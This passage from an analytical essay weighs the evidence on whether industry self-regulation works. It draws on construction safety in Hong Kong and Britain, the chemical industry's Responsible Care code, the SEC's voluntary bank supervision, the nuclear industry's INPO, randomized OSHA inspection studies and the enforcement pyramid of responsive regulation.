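| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accidents per 1,000 workers** | 248 | 198 | 150 | 115 | 85 | 68 |
| **Deaths per 1,000 workers** | 0.709 | 0.663 | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.328 | 0.390 |
| **Deaths** | 56 | 47 | 29 | 28 | 24 | 25 |

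Almost three-quarters of the fall in the accident rate had happened by 2001, before the regulation took effect, so it is hard to credit the new safety systems with most of it. Some contractors may have prepared early, though, since the legislature had approved the rules in 1999. The death rate hardly changed after 2000, but with fewer than 30 deaths a year, a small real improvement would be hard to see. The Audit Commission credited the government, contractors, employers and workers together, and the figures probably don't support a more specific conclusion.

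As the customer for public works, the government could also suspend contractors from bidding. A contractor that caused a serious incident, or had five safety convictions within six months on one contract, was supposed to go before a panel that could recommend suspension. For a firm that depends on public contracts, this is a much greater threat than a fine of a few thousand dollars. The works bureau held 94 panels between January 2000 and October 2004, but it counted convictions by hand and overlooked four contractors, two of which had their prosecutions quashed on appeal. It relied on newspapers to identify serious injuries on private sites, so it could miss injuries that the press did not cover.

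By early 2005 Hong Kong was moving back towards enforcement. The Labour Department had revised its guidelines in May 2004 so that officers would take legal action against contractors who ignored the safety management rules. It was also reviewing whether to extend the rules to smaller firms, after deciding a year earlier that they lacked the knowledge, money and staff to comply.

### Small builders out of sight

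Small jobs were the weakest part of Hong Kong's system. Minor repairs, maintenance and alterations accounted for 34% of its construction accidents in 2003 and about 36% in the first half of 2004. Most of these jobs were short and involved only a few people, so contractors did not have to notify anyone. The Commissioner for Labour compared finding them to "guerrilla warfare". His officers patrolled streets and shopping malls, and by the second half of 2004, 46% of their site inspections were of minor works. Property managers could report dangerous jobs under a voluntary scheme, but many of the old buildings most in need of repair had no property manager.

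Where inspectors are scarcer, even large builders work largely unsupervised. South African contractors scored high for self-regulation on a questionnaire by Windapo and colleagues, who also interviewed three people in the industry. One, a project manager with more than 20 years' experience, did not believe that companies could regulate themselves without dedicated training and a better understanding of the law's purpose. Another thought that large contractors did it better because they could afford a safety department. Windapo and colleagues cite similar findings by Umeokafor that self-regulation in Nigeria led to low safety standards and particularly disadvantaged small firms.

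Windapo and colleagues suggest that the South African government should make up for weak enforcement by favouring self-regulating firms when it awards contracts, and by making contractors advertise their scores next to their official grades. These rewards would encourage firms to take part, but also to exaggerate. A contractor that has never trained its scaffolders could tick the same boxes on the questionnaire as one that trains them every month, and win the same advantage while spending much less. Windapo and colleagues leave it to later research to establish whether firms with high scores have fewer accidents. Until that is done, the government would not know whether it was rewarding safer firms.

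Britain, with a far stronger inspectorate, had a similar divide between large and small builders. In 2008, more than three decades after the Robens committee had called for more self-regulation, the government asked Rita Donaghy to lead an inquiry into deaths in construction. In *One Death is too Many*, Donaghy (2009) found major improvements in health and safety at the larger companies, and concluded that fatalities fell where companies took the lead in managing safety. But the main contractor usually subcontracted most of the work, much of it to people who were self-employed, at least on paper. Workers further down the subcontracting chain had less secure jobs and were less satisfied with how their sites managed safety.

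Donaghy wanted closer monitoring of the firms that were "out of sight". She proposed explicit legal duties for directors, and licences for those who supply gangs of labourers to building firms. She also recommended that officials considering applications under the Building Regulations look at how the builder would manage safety on the site. This would have extended a system concerned with the building itself to cover workers' safety, and given the state an early chance to check small firms that a safety inspector might never find.

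She doubted that workers could soon build a safety culture from the bottom up, because their representation was weak. This weakness is a serious obstacle to copying California's committees. Unlike a union carpenter on a large site, a labourer whom a subcontractor hired for the week probably can't stop dangerous work without losing his job.

Penalties in Britain could also be very slow. At the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, Donaghy watched the end of a five-year case about a fatal accident.

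### Would more inspections have helped?

American evidence gives reason to doubt that sending more inspectors to building sites would be enough. In *Assessing OSHA Performance*, Weil examined construction firms between 1987 and 1993. They faced a high probability of inspection each year, far above the rate for American workplaces in general, but the inspections had only a modest effect on whether they complied with OSHA's standards.

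Weil also found that the standards inspectors cited most often diverged from the main causes of deaths and injuries on building sites, which limits what even perfect enforcement could achieve. In the 1966 study that the Robens committee cited, clear breaches accounted for only 50 of 270 accidents on British building sites. If more inspections had removed a quarter of those breaches, and the accidents they caused had fallen in proportion, there would have been about 12 or 13 fewer accidents, a reduction of less than 5%.

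These results count against the view that inspections alone will make self-regulation work, but they don't show that builders would behave just as well without inspections. Weil studied firms that were already being inspected, so his results can't show what would happen if the threat disappeared. He argues that OSHA concentrated on large, prominent companies that often were not the main source of the problem. A tenth visit to a national contractor with its own safety staff may well achieve less than a first visit to a roofer who has none. The penalties may also have been too small. If the average fine for a serious violation was still near $180 when his study period began, the deterrence condition would predict a weak response however often inspectors came.

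Comparing American states gives a rough test of whether stricter enforcement works better. State officials enforce safety rules in 21 states, and OSHA, the federal agency, enforces them in the rest. The rules are nearly the same everywhere, so differences in results may come from the way officials enforce them. Morantz found that state inspectors typically cited fewer violations than federal inspectors and collected lower fines for each one. Her paper *Construction Site Regulation and OSHA Decentralization* reports that repeat inspections of the same site or firm significantly reduced later violations only under federal enforcement. This fits the prediction that checks and penalties work better together than apart. Her inspection data, like Weil's, covered large firms, and the states that run their own enforcement may differ from the others in ways that also affect safety.

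Morantz's results on injuries are harder to explain. Federal enforcement, which was stricter, was associated with significantly fewer non-fatal construction injuries but significantly more deaths. She offers two explanations that she considers equally possible. Each style of enforcement may be better at preventing a different kind of accident, or firms under federal enforcement may report fewer of their non-fatal injuries.

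The second explanation is plausible because the figures for non-fatal injuries came from a survey that the firms filled in themselves, while the government's census of deaths drew on a variety of sources. An employer can persuade a worker with a sprained back to take a few days off and say nothing, but a death is much harder to conceal. If stricter enforcement makes firms report less, a fall in recorded injuries could reflect either safer sites or less reporting.

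The same doubt applies to Hong Kong, where the accident rate fell by 73% between 1998 and 2003 and the death rate fell by 45%. The accident rate may have fallen further because the new precautions were better at preventing minor injuries than fatal ones, or because employers stopped reporting minor injuries. In a random sample of 30 accident forms, the Audit Commission found 12 that employers had sent in after the normal deadline, but the sample could not show how many accidents went unreported.

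## What happened in chemicals, investment banking and nuclear power?

The American chemical industry allows a better test of self-regulation than building sites do, because chemical plants stay in one place and public figures on toxic releases let researchers compare members of the industry's scheme with non-members over many years. Investment banking and nuclear power provide less data, but comparing them is useful because outsiders could look inside firms in both industries, while only nuclear firms faced a regulator that could shut down their plants.

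### A code without outside checks

Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, which may be why Bhopal had hurt other firms too. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, responded with a code called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt it. (The association later became the American Chemistry Council.)

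*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes more than 100 management practices in the code, on matters such as emergency planning, pollution and employee safety. The code set out actions for firms to take but not results for them to achieve. For example, firms had to reduce their waste and releases continually, but the code didn't specify by how much. A firm could comply by redesigning a process to eliminate a toxic solvent, or by using less paper in its offices.

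Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association hoped executives would be embarrassed at closed meetings if their firms lagged behind their peers, and it ran workshops where firms could learn to cut waste better.

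### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox had data on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these firms belonged to the scheme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. The other firms served as the comparison group.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They based the weights on the size of the spill that triggers emergency rules, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's weighted emissions with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

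The firms in the scheme were larger than the others, concentrated more on chemicals and were better known, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students which companies they recognised. Members also polluted more than comparable firms and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. This is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it seems, because the first participants already belonged to the association when it adopted the code, so they can't all have joined to be associated with the code. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

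The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, which members could cite as progress, but non-members' reductions accelerated more. After adjusting for size and other differences, King and Lenox estimated that non-members' annual rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher from 1990 onwards than before, while members' rate rose by only about 2 points. One possible reason is that the scheme drew campaigners' attention to the firms outside it, in which case its benefit came from non-members rather than members.

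A direct comparison for the years after 1990 also showed members improving more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox checked whether firms' performance changed after they joined or left, and found no statistically significant effect. Few firms did either, so this check could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990. There is therefore fairly good evidence that members improved no faster than non-members, but only weak evidence that they improved more slowly.

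Neither comparison rules out self-selection. A firm that finds it hard to cut pollution has more reason to want to be seen as a member, so members might improve slowly even if the code helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, deal with this by looking for reasons to join that have nothing to do with the plant whose pollution they measure. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes joining the scheme cheaper or more attractive for Dow. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. If plants like that one then pollute less than similar plants whose owners faced no such pressure, the code is probably the cause.

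The method assumes that events in New Jersey affect the Louisiana plant only through membership. The scheme would look better than it was if Dow's engineers copied the New Jersey clean-up in Louisiana, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest work there. For firms with only one plant, about a quarter of the sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to use other predictors of membership, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before the code existed.

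An early version of their study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In a simple comparison, members' plants emitted about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. After correction for self-selection, the gap shrank to a few per cent and was no longer statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of progress. The estimate changed a good deal between versions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but neither version found that the scheme reduced pollution on average.

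The same two researchers reached a much more favourable result for accidents. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*). The main estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) is that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the scheme, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is uncertain. For a company with 50 plants, the first estimate means three fewer serious accidents every two years, and the second means one fewer every three years.

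This result is some evidence against the view that a code without checks or penalties achieves nothing. A possible explanation, which would fit the deterrence condition, is that accidents cost the firm much more than routine pollution does. An explosion destroys the firm's equipment and stops its production, while a legal discharge from a chimney mostly harms the neighbours. Workshops on safer processes would then help firms make changes that were already in their financial interest, without any need for enforcement.

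### How the scheme protected the industry's reputation

The association had more success in improving the industry's reputation, which had also been one of its aims, than in improving its conduct. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations departed from their expected values over the next five days.

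Before Bhopal, the average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3%. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the program began.

Other things also changed around 1990. Investors may have become less nervous as Bhopal receded, although Barnett and King tested for a gradual fading of concern and found no significant sign of it. They also found that the improvement came from a change in how accidents at members' plants affected other firms. Before the code, these accidents hurt other firms' shares more than accidents at non-members' plants did, and afterwards this extra harm disappeared. The whole industry benefited, since members' shares were no safer from a rival's accident than non-members' shares.

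Barnett and King think the explanation is outreach. Responsible Care required firms to tell their neighbours about the risks of their plants, and members gave thousands of plant tours. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he had lost his earlier fears. He still expected accidents, but he valued the company's openness. Someone who already knows what a plant makes and what can go wrong there learns little from a small leak, while a neighbour who knows nothing may take it as a warning of another Bhopal. Barnett and King did not measure how much outreach each firm did, so this part of their account remains a hypothesis.

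A scheme can therefore protect an industry's reputation without reducing its pollution. Suppose a plant releases 100 tonnes of solvent a year. Its managers show the neighbours the alarms and the emergency team, and give them a telephone number to call. The neighbours may feel safer, and they may be right about the risk of an explosion, but the plant still releases 100 tonnes a year. King and Lenox make a similar point by comparing chemical firms with fishermen. Fishermen who take too many fish soon have fewer to catch, whereas pollution hurts a chemical firm mainly by damaging its reputation. The firm can repair its reputation by changing its conduct or by changing the public's opinion.

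Outreach can be honest, and a public that understands an industry's risks may make better decisions about it. But if a scheme calms the public without reducing the harm, it weakens the threat of a law that might have done so.

### What certification changed

The association introduced outside checks slowly. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that the association added a voluntary peer review in 1996. Reviewers checked whether a firm had suitable management systems, but did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions. In 2002 the association announced a larger reform. By then government rules covered 75% of the original code, up from 13% in 1988, so a firm could no longer distinguish itself much by following the code.

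Under the reform, each member had to set up a system for planning, carrying out and reviewing its work on health, safety, security and the environment. Independent accredited auditors would examine the system at the firm's headquarters and plants. Certification began in 2005. All members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. The association also required members to publish environmental data.

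Andrew King, who worked on two of the studies above, thought the reforms helped. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that after some resistance the industry responded constructively to his and Lenox's findings, and brought in new leadership, third-party verification and a system for disciplining firms that broke the rules. He also cites research from 2005 suggesting that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced their toxic waste, though that research was too early to show what certification achieved.

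Later studies had the necessary years of data and are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, and found no statistically significant effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

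Certification may have changed little because auditors could establish whether a firm had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the certificate did not require emissions to fall to any particular level. A firm that set itself an easy target and carefully recorded its progress could pass. A promise of continual improvement by an unspecified amount gives an auditor little basis for finding a breach.

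Audits of management systems are sometimes useful, though. The association modelled its certification partly on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that doesn't set emission limits either. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies in which plants with ISO 14001 certificates cut their pollution more than plants without them, and a third that found no benefit. Plants usually chose to seek that certificate, whereas chemical firms had to accept certification or leave their trade association. Firms that volunteer for an audit may be more willing to act on what it finds.

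### Supervision that investment banks could leave

The SEC could see far more of what investment banks did than the chemical association could see of its members' activities, but it still lacked the power to compel. The law gave it authority over the brokerage firms inside the large Wall Street groups, but no comparable authority over the parent companies. In 2004 it offered to supervise whole groups under the voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined. European rules gave them a reason to join by requiring foreign financial groups to have a supervisor for the whole group.

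The SEC could then examine the parents' finances and discuss their risks with senior managers. But no statute allowed it to make a parent company hold more capital, keep enough cash to survive a panic or borrow less. These obligations depended on the bank's consent, and a bank could leave the programme if it disliked the SEC's demands. A supervisor in this position has to consider how much it can demand before the firm leaves.

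In March 2008 Bear Stearns nearly collapsed and agreed to a sale to JPMorgan Chase. In September Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Merrill Lynch agreed to a sale to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. This left the programme with no firms to supervise. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended it later that month and argued that its voluntary design, which left banks free to withdraw, had weakened it from the start.

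Cox's explanation is plausible, but it suited his agency because it blamed gaps in the law rather than the SEC's use of its access. Washington Mutual, a savings bank, failed in the same month even though its regulator had full legal powers. The programme shows that a supervisor with good access can still fail to prevent a disaster, but five firms in one financial crisis are too little evidence to judge how much difference a power to compel would have made.

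### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

Nuclear power is the most favourable of the three cases. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at every plant. Its founding chairman said that an event at one plant could affect all the others, and concluded that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King). Chemical executives had much the same fear after Bhopal, but the utilities responded with a stronger system.

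INPO inspects plants with teams that include experienced staff from other utilities, and it rates each plant based on what they find. It shares the ratings with the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run company has to face peers who know about it. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account, so a poor rating costs the utility money. In the early years of Responsible Care, chemical executives could put similar pressure on one another, but they relied on what each firm reported about itself.

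INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that has its own inspectors and can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which could then inspect the plant itself, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored INPO's private criticism therefore risked losing the income from a reactor. Rare disclosures were enough to make members take this threat seriously.

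Joseph Rees, whose study of Californian building sites appeared earlier, concluded in his book *Hostages of Each Other* that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox summarise three advantages he saw INPO as having over the chemical industry's programme. It had fewer companies to watch. Government regulation also limited competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival. The third advantage was the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

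The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the chemical data in one respect, because there is no group of non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to join a scheme at the same time. Three Mile Island had also given every utility a strong reason to be more careful, with or without INPO. Rees observed the system in detail but could not determine how the same reactors would have performed without it.

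INPO is also a poor model for a government that can neither check firms nor punish them, because the NRC can do both. INPO shows how an industry body can add frequent, expert inspections to a strong regulator's work. King and Lenox infer from the two industries that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to judge a firm fairly and know enough to judge it correctly. Such people may be hard to find in industries that disclose less than American chemical firms had to.

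The table gives Responsible Care two rows, because certification changed who did the checking.

| | Verification | Sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible Care before certification, 1989–2004** | Firms assessed themselves, with voluntary peer review from 1996. | Embarrassment among peers. The association could expel members but did not do so in the first decade. | No reduction in pollution compared with non-members, and possibly an increase. Probably fewer serious accidents. Less harm to other firms' share prices when a member had an accident. |
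| **Responsible Care with certification, from 2005** | Independent auditors examined management systems but did not hold firms to emission limits. | Firms needed the certificate to meet the terms of membership. | No detectable further effect on emissions or accidents up to 2010. |
| **Consolidated Supervised Entities, 2004–2008** | The SEC could examine the whole group as long as the bank consented. | No legal power to make a parent company hold more capital or borrow less, and banks could leave. | One of the five banks went bankrupt, two agreed to sales and two moved to another supervisor. |
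| **Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, from 1979** | Expert teams inspected plants, and the NRC made its own inspections. | Poor ratings before peers, higher insurance costs and, through the NRC, closure of a plant. | Rees credits it with a large reduction in accident risk, but there is no comparison group. |

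## Do trust, oversight and sanctions each make a difference?

American nuclear utilities faced expert inspections, peer pressure and the threat of closure at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from INPO's record how much each one mattered. Studies of other industries come closer to separating the effects of oversight, sanctions and trust, though none isolates any of them completely.

### What one inspection achieves

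Oversight means someone outside the firm examines what it does. It may work before an inspector arrives, because managers expect a visit. It may also work during the visit, if the inspector points out a hazard the managers had missed.

Ordinary inspections are poor evidence of either effect. Inspectors tend to go where accidents have just happened, and injury rates usually fall after a bad year whether or not anyone visits. From 1996 to 2006, however, Cal/OSHA in California chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. All were single-site firms, and each pair came from the same industry and part of the state.

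Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs. Levine (2012) told Congress that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, although they could not rule out an 8% fall in sales.

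They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspections can change how carefully a firm keeps its own records. Levine notes that after OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. Morantz suspected that strict enforcement made builders report fewer injuries, but these fines apparently made manufacturers report more. The effect may depend on whether inspectors punish firms for having injuries or for hiding them.

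Levine called the study a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evidence, but a Department of Labor review rated its evidence "moderate". The inspection agency had selected firms by lottery, but the researchers did not know which firms had entered and lost, so they had to find their own comparison firms. Some of these might have been selected but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. The objection is fair but probably does not invalidate the study, since injuries at the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

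The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection lottery, and this time they knew which workplaces had lost. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports on 13,251 workplaces outside construction that OSHA had selected for their high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Winning the lottery led to 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work over the year of the inspection and the next three years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result this large about 7 times in 100, so Arnold Ventures calls the evidence suggestive.

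OSHA visited only about 80% of the winners, which implies that an actual visit reduced these injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries per workplace. At about $3,400 a visit, OSHA spent roughly $4,250 per injury prevented. The true effect may be larger, because OSHA also visited about a quarter of the losers within three years. But the federal study had a better comparison group and far more workplaces, so a few per cent is probably a safer estimate than 9%.

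These studies measure what a visit adds when every firm already knows an inspector might come, so they can't show what would happen if there were no inspectors. Because the inspectors could also cite and fine firms, the studies do not test oversight without sanctions.

Fear of a fine may still not explain most of the effect. Levine estimates that an inspection in California saved about $33,000 in workers' compensation costs over five years. He puts the total saving to employers and their insurers, including lost production and similar costs, at between $98,000 and $197,000, though this range relies on an insurer's survey of executives. If the precautions were cheap, many firms had been neglecting measures that would have paid for themselves. In that case, even an inspector with no power to punish could help by telling managers about a hazard or making them think about it.

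### More visits to Indian factories

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with an environmental regulator in India to test the effect of more oversight. They doubled the rate of inspection at one group of plants. Officials normally chose which plants to visit, but the extra inspections had to be random. The plants that received them complied only slightly more with the pollution rules.

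The deterrence condition implies that extra visits will achieve little if no penalty follows. But the experiment changed only the number of visits, not the penalties, so it cannot show that heavier penalties would have made the visits work.

Duflo and colleagues have a different explanation, that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When officials used their own judgement, they visited half the plants less than once a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. The extra inspections were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that officials assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

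This explanation is compatible with the deterrence condition. Suppose that officials act only against plants that emit more than five times the legal limit. A plant at twice the limit is breaking the law, but a second visit would not expose it to any penalty. A second visit to a plant at six times the limit would make a penalty more likely. Extra inspections would then work only where the regulator was prepared to act on what it found.

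A weak regulator can't easily copy this targeting, because it would need to know roughly which plants are dirty before sending inspectors. Duflo and colleagues found that even the regulator they studied had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Random inspections seem to have achieved more in California than in India, for at least two possible reasons. The Californian study compared inspected firms with firms that had gone at least two years without an inspection, while the Indian experiment added visits to an existing programme, and a firm may learn more from its first visit than from its third. Injuries also cost an employer more than pollution does, which may explain both this difference and the similar one under Responsible Care.

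### Did OSHA's penalties make firms hire safety staff?

A sanction can make a firm correct a particular breach, or persuade it to start looking for breaches itself. The second effect is more valuable to a government that wants self-regulation. Pedersen (2000), in *Industrial Responses to Constrained OSHA Regulation*, looked for this second effect in American manufacturing during the 1970s, when OSHA had just begun to enforce its rules.

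He used two national surveys, each of more than 4,000 workplaces, from 1972–74 and 1981–83. For each branch of manufacturing, he calculated how much the share of plants with their own safety professional had risen. The surveys counted people as safety professionals only if they spent at least half their time on hazards. He compared the increase with the number of inspections, citations and penalties per 1,000 workers in that branch.

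Among plants with fewer than 200 workers, the share with a safety professional rose more in branches where OSHA had been more active, by every measure of activity Pedersen used. Each measure accounted for 27% to 36% of the variation between branches. Among larger plants, only citations for serious violations and the size of penalties had a statistically significant relationship with hiring, and each accounted for nearly half the variation.

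Pedersen concludes that large plants respond only to serious coercion, perhaps because a small fine means little to them. This is plausible, but he may also have had too little data on large plants to detect an effect. The correlation between inspections and hiring was only slightly lower for large plants (0.51) than for small ones (0.59), but it was based on 10 branches of industry rather than 17, which may be why it was not statistically significant.

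The study also can't separate the effect of penalties from that of inspections, because branches with many inspections also had many citations and penalties, with correlations between the measures of 0.82 or more. Danger may explain both why some industries attracted inspectors and why they hired safety staff, without one causing the other. Plants can also ignore the safety officers they hire, so hiring them doesn't prove that safety improved.

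Still, the pattern would be surprising if firms had been willing to organise their own safety work regardless of state pressure. Morantz's finding that repeat inspections reduced violations only under the stricter federal system also suggests that this pressure matters. Pedersen recommends that a government encouraging self-regulation keep its power to coerce, which seems sensible even though his correlations support it only weakly.

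### When is trust warranted?

Trust between a regulator and an industry can be defined as the regulator's well-founded belief that firms will tell the truth about their problems, including problems that no inspector would find. This definition is more useful than describing trust as good relations, as people often do. A firm can justify the regulator's belief by reporting its own failures over many years, or by letting its workers speak to officials in private.

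Trust of this kind lets a regulator concentrate its inspections on fewer firms. A regulator with 100 inspection days a year and 100 firms can give each firm one day. If it can safely leave 60 of them to report their own problems, it can spend two and a half days on each of the other 40. But if it is wrong about the 60, it will no longer be inspecting firms that are hiding problems.

A regulator can also trust an industry for bad reasons. In Le Coze and Journé's essay collection *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors* (2024), Le Coze blames the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident partly on a critical lack of independence between the Japanese state and private interests. Officials who depend on an industry may accept its assurances because doubting them would be awkward.

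The same collection has two chapters on Norway's offshore oil industry, where the state, employers and unions govern safety together. Lindøe calls this tripartite system a key to managing risk when responsibility is spread among many bodies, and Forseth emphasises the power of dialogue. Because the unions take part, the regulator does not have to rely on the company alone for information. If a company claims that it tests a safety valve every month, the people who work beside the valve know whether it does. A regulator that hears from them has some basis for trusting the company's other reports.

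As at San Onofre, this depends on workers who can contradict their employer without losing their jobs. Norway's regulator also has legal powers, so the offshore regime is an example of trust supported by sanctions and can't show what trust would achieve without them.

Programmes that reward trustworthy firms with fewer inspections often report excellent results, but Levine uses OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, the federal scheme that followed San Onofre, to explain why such results may mean little. Members must have injury rates below their industry's average to join, so their low rates don't show that the programme works. Even a fall in their injuries proves little. Suppose that 100 firms with average rates adopt the programme's methods, and that the methods are worthless. Two years later, 30 of the firms have fewer injuries by chance, and only those 30 can join. The programme would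 then have 30 members whose records improved after they adopted its methods.

The best evidence on which promises firms keep comes from pollution control. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They wanted to know when a public commitment to self-regulate led to better conduct, and they report three main findings:

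- Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely.
- They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.
- Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

The first finding supports oversight, including oversight of rivals. One possible reason is that a firm can afford to keep an expensive promise if its competitors can't save money by breaking theirs. The third finding is a warning to governments that hope self-regulation will reform the worst firms.

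Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) describes a companion study by the same two researchers of a self-policing programme at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). On average, facilities that joined had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators then scrutinised them less. The study found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records, but no such evidence among those with problem histories. Regulators therefore seem to have eased their scrutiny where a facility's record gave them good reason to trust it.

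### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator often can't tell in advance which firms will be candid and which will have to be made to obey. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that it base its approach on how each firm behaves. They drew the regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion as the wide base because most cases should end there. Above it come warning letters, then civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a firm refuses to cooperate and comes down again when the firm reforms.

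They drew a similar pyramid for whole industries, in which a government begins with self-regulation. If that fails, it moves to enforced self-regulation, and then to its own detailed rules backed by punishment.

In this design, the regulator begins by trusting the firm, uses oversight to check whether that trust was justified, and can impose sanctions if it was not. It advises firms that made an honest mistake and increases the penalty for those that keep breaking the rules.

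Suppose a firm saves $1 million a year by leaving out a safeguard, and an inspector visits once a year and always notices that it is missing. After the first visit the regulator sends a letter, after the second it imposes a fine of $500,000, and after the third it orders the firm to stop work, which would cost the firm $10 million. If the firm considers only money, it will ignore the letter, pay the fine and install the safeguard before the third visit. The threat of the stop order changes the firm's conduct, so the regulator doesn't have to issue it. If the regulator could only repeat the fine, the firm would pay $500,000 every year to save $1 million and would never install the safeguard.

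The example also shows a drawback of starting gently, since the firm goes without the safeguard for two years and ends up $1.5 million better off. A fine of more than $1 million would have ended the breach sooner. A pyramid therefore needs useful steps in the middle as well as a frightening one at the top. The Robens committee's improvement and prohibition notices would have given Britain's factory inspectors such steps.

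The pyramid works better in industries where the regulator deals with the same firms repeatedly. A builder who finishes the job before the second visit never faces more than a warning letter. The harm from an early breach also has to be tolerable, because friendly advice is an inadequate response to a first breach that could destroy a town. And the regulator has to know whether a firm has changed its behaviour to decide whether to move up or down the pyramid.

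### Does coercion destroy cooperation?

Critics of coercion argue that threats undermine the willingness to cooperate that self-regulation depends on. A manager who has always reported problems may stop if each report brings a fine. Braithwaite heard something similar from the drug executive whose staff answered only the questions government inspectors asked.

Suppose that 80 of 100 firms are careful and 20 are not. A harsh campaign against all of them brings 15 of the careless firms into line, but it also leads 20 of the careful ones to stop volunteering information. For a regulator that depends on firms to report hidden faults, that loss could outweigh the gain.

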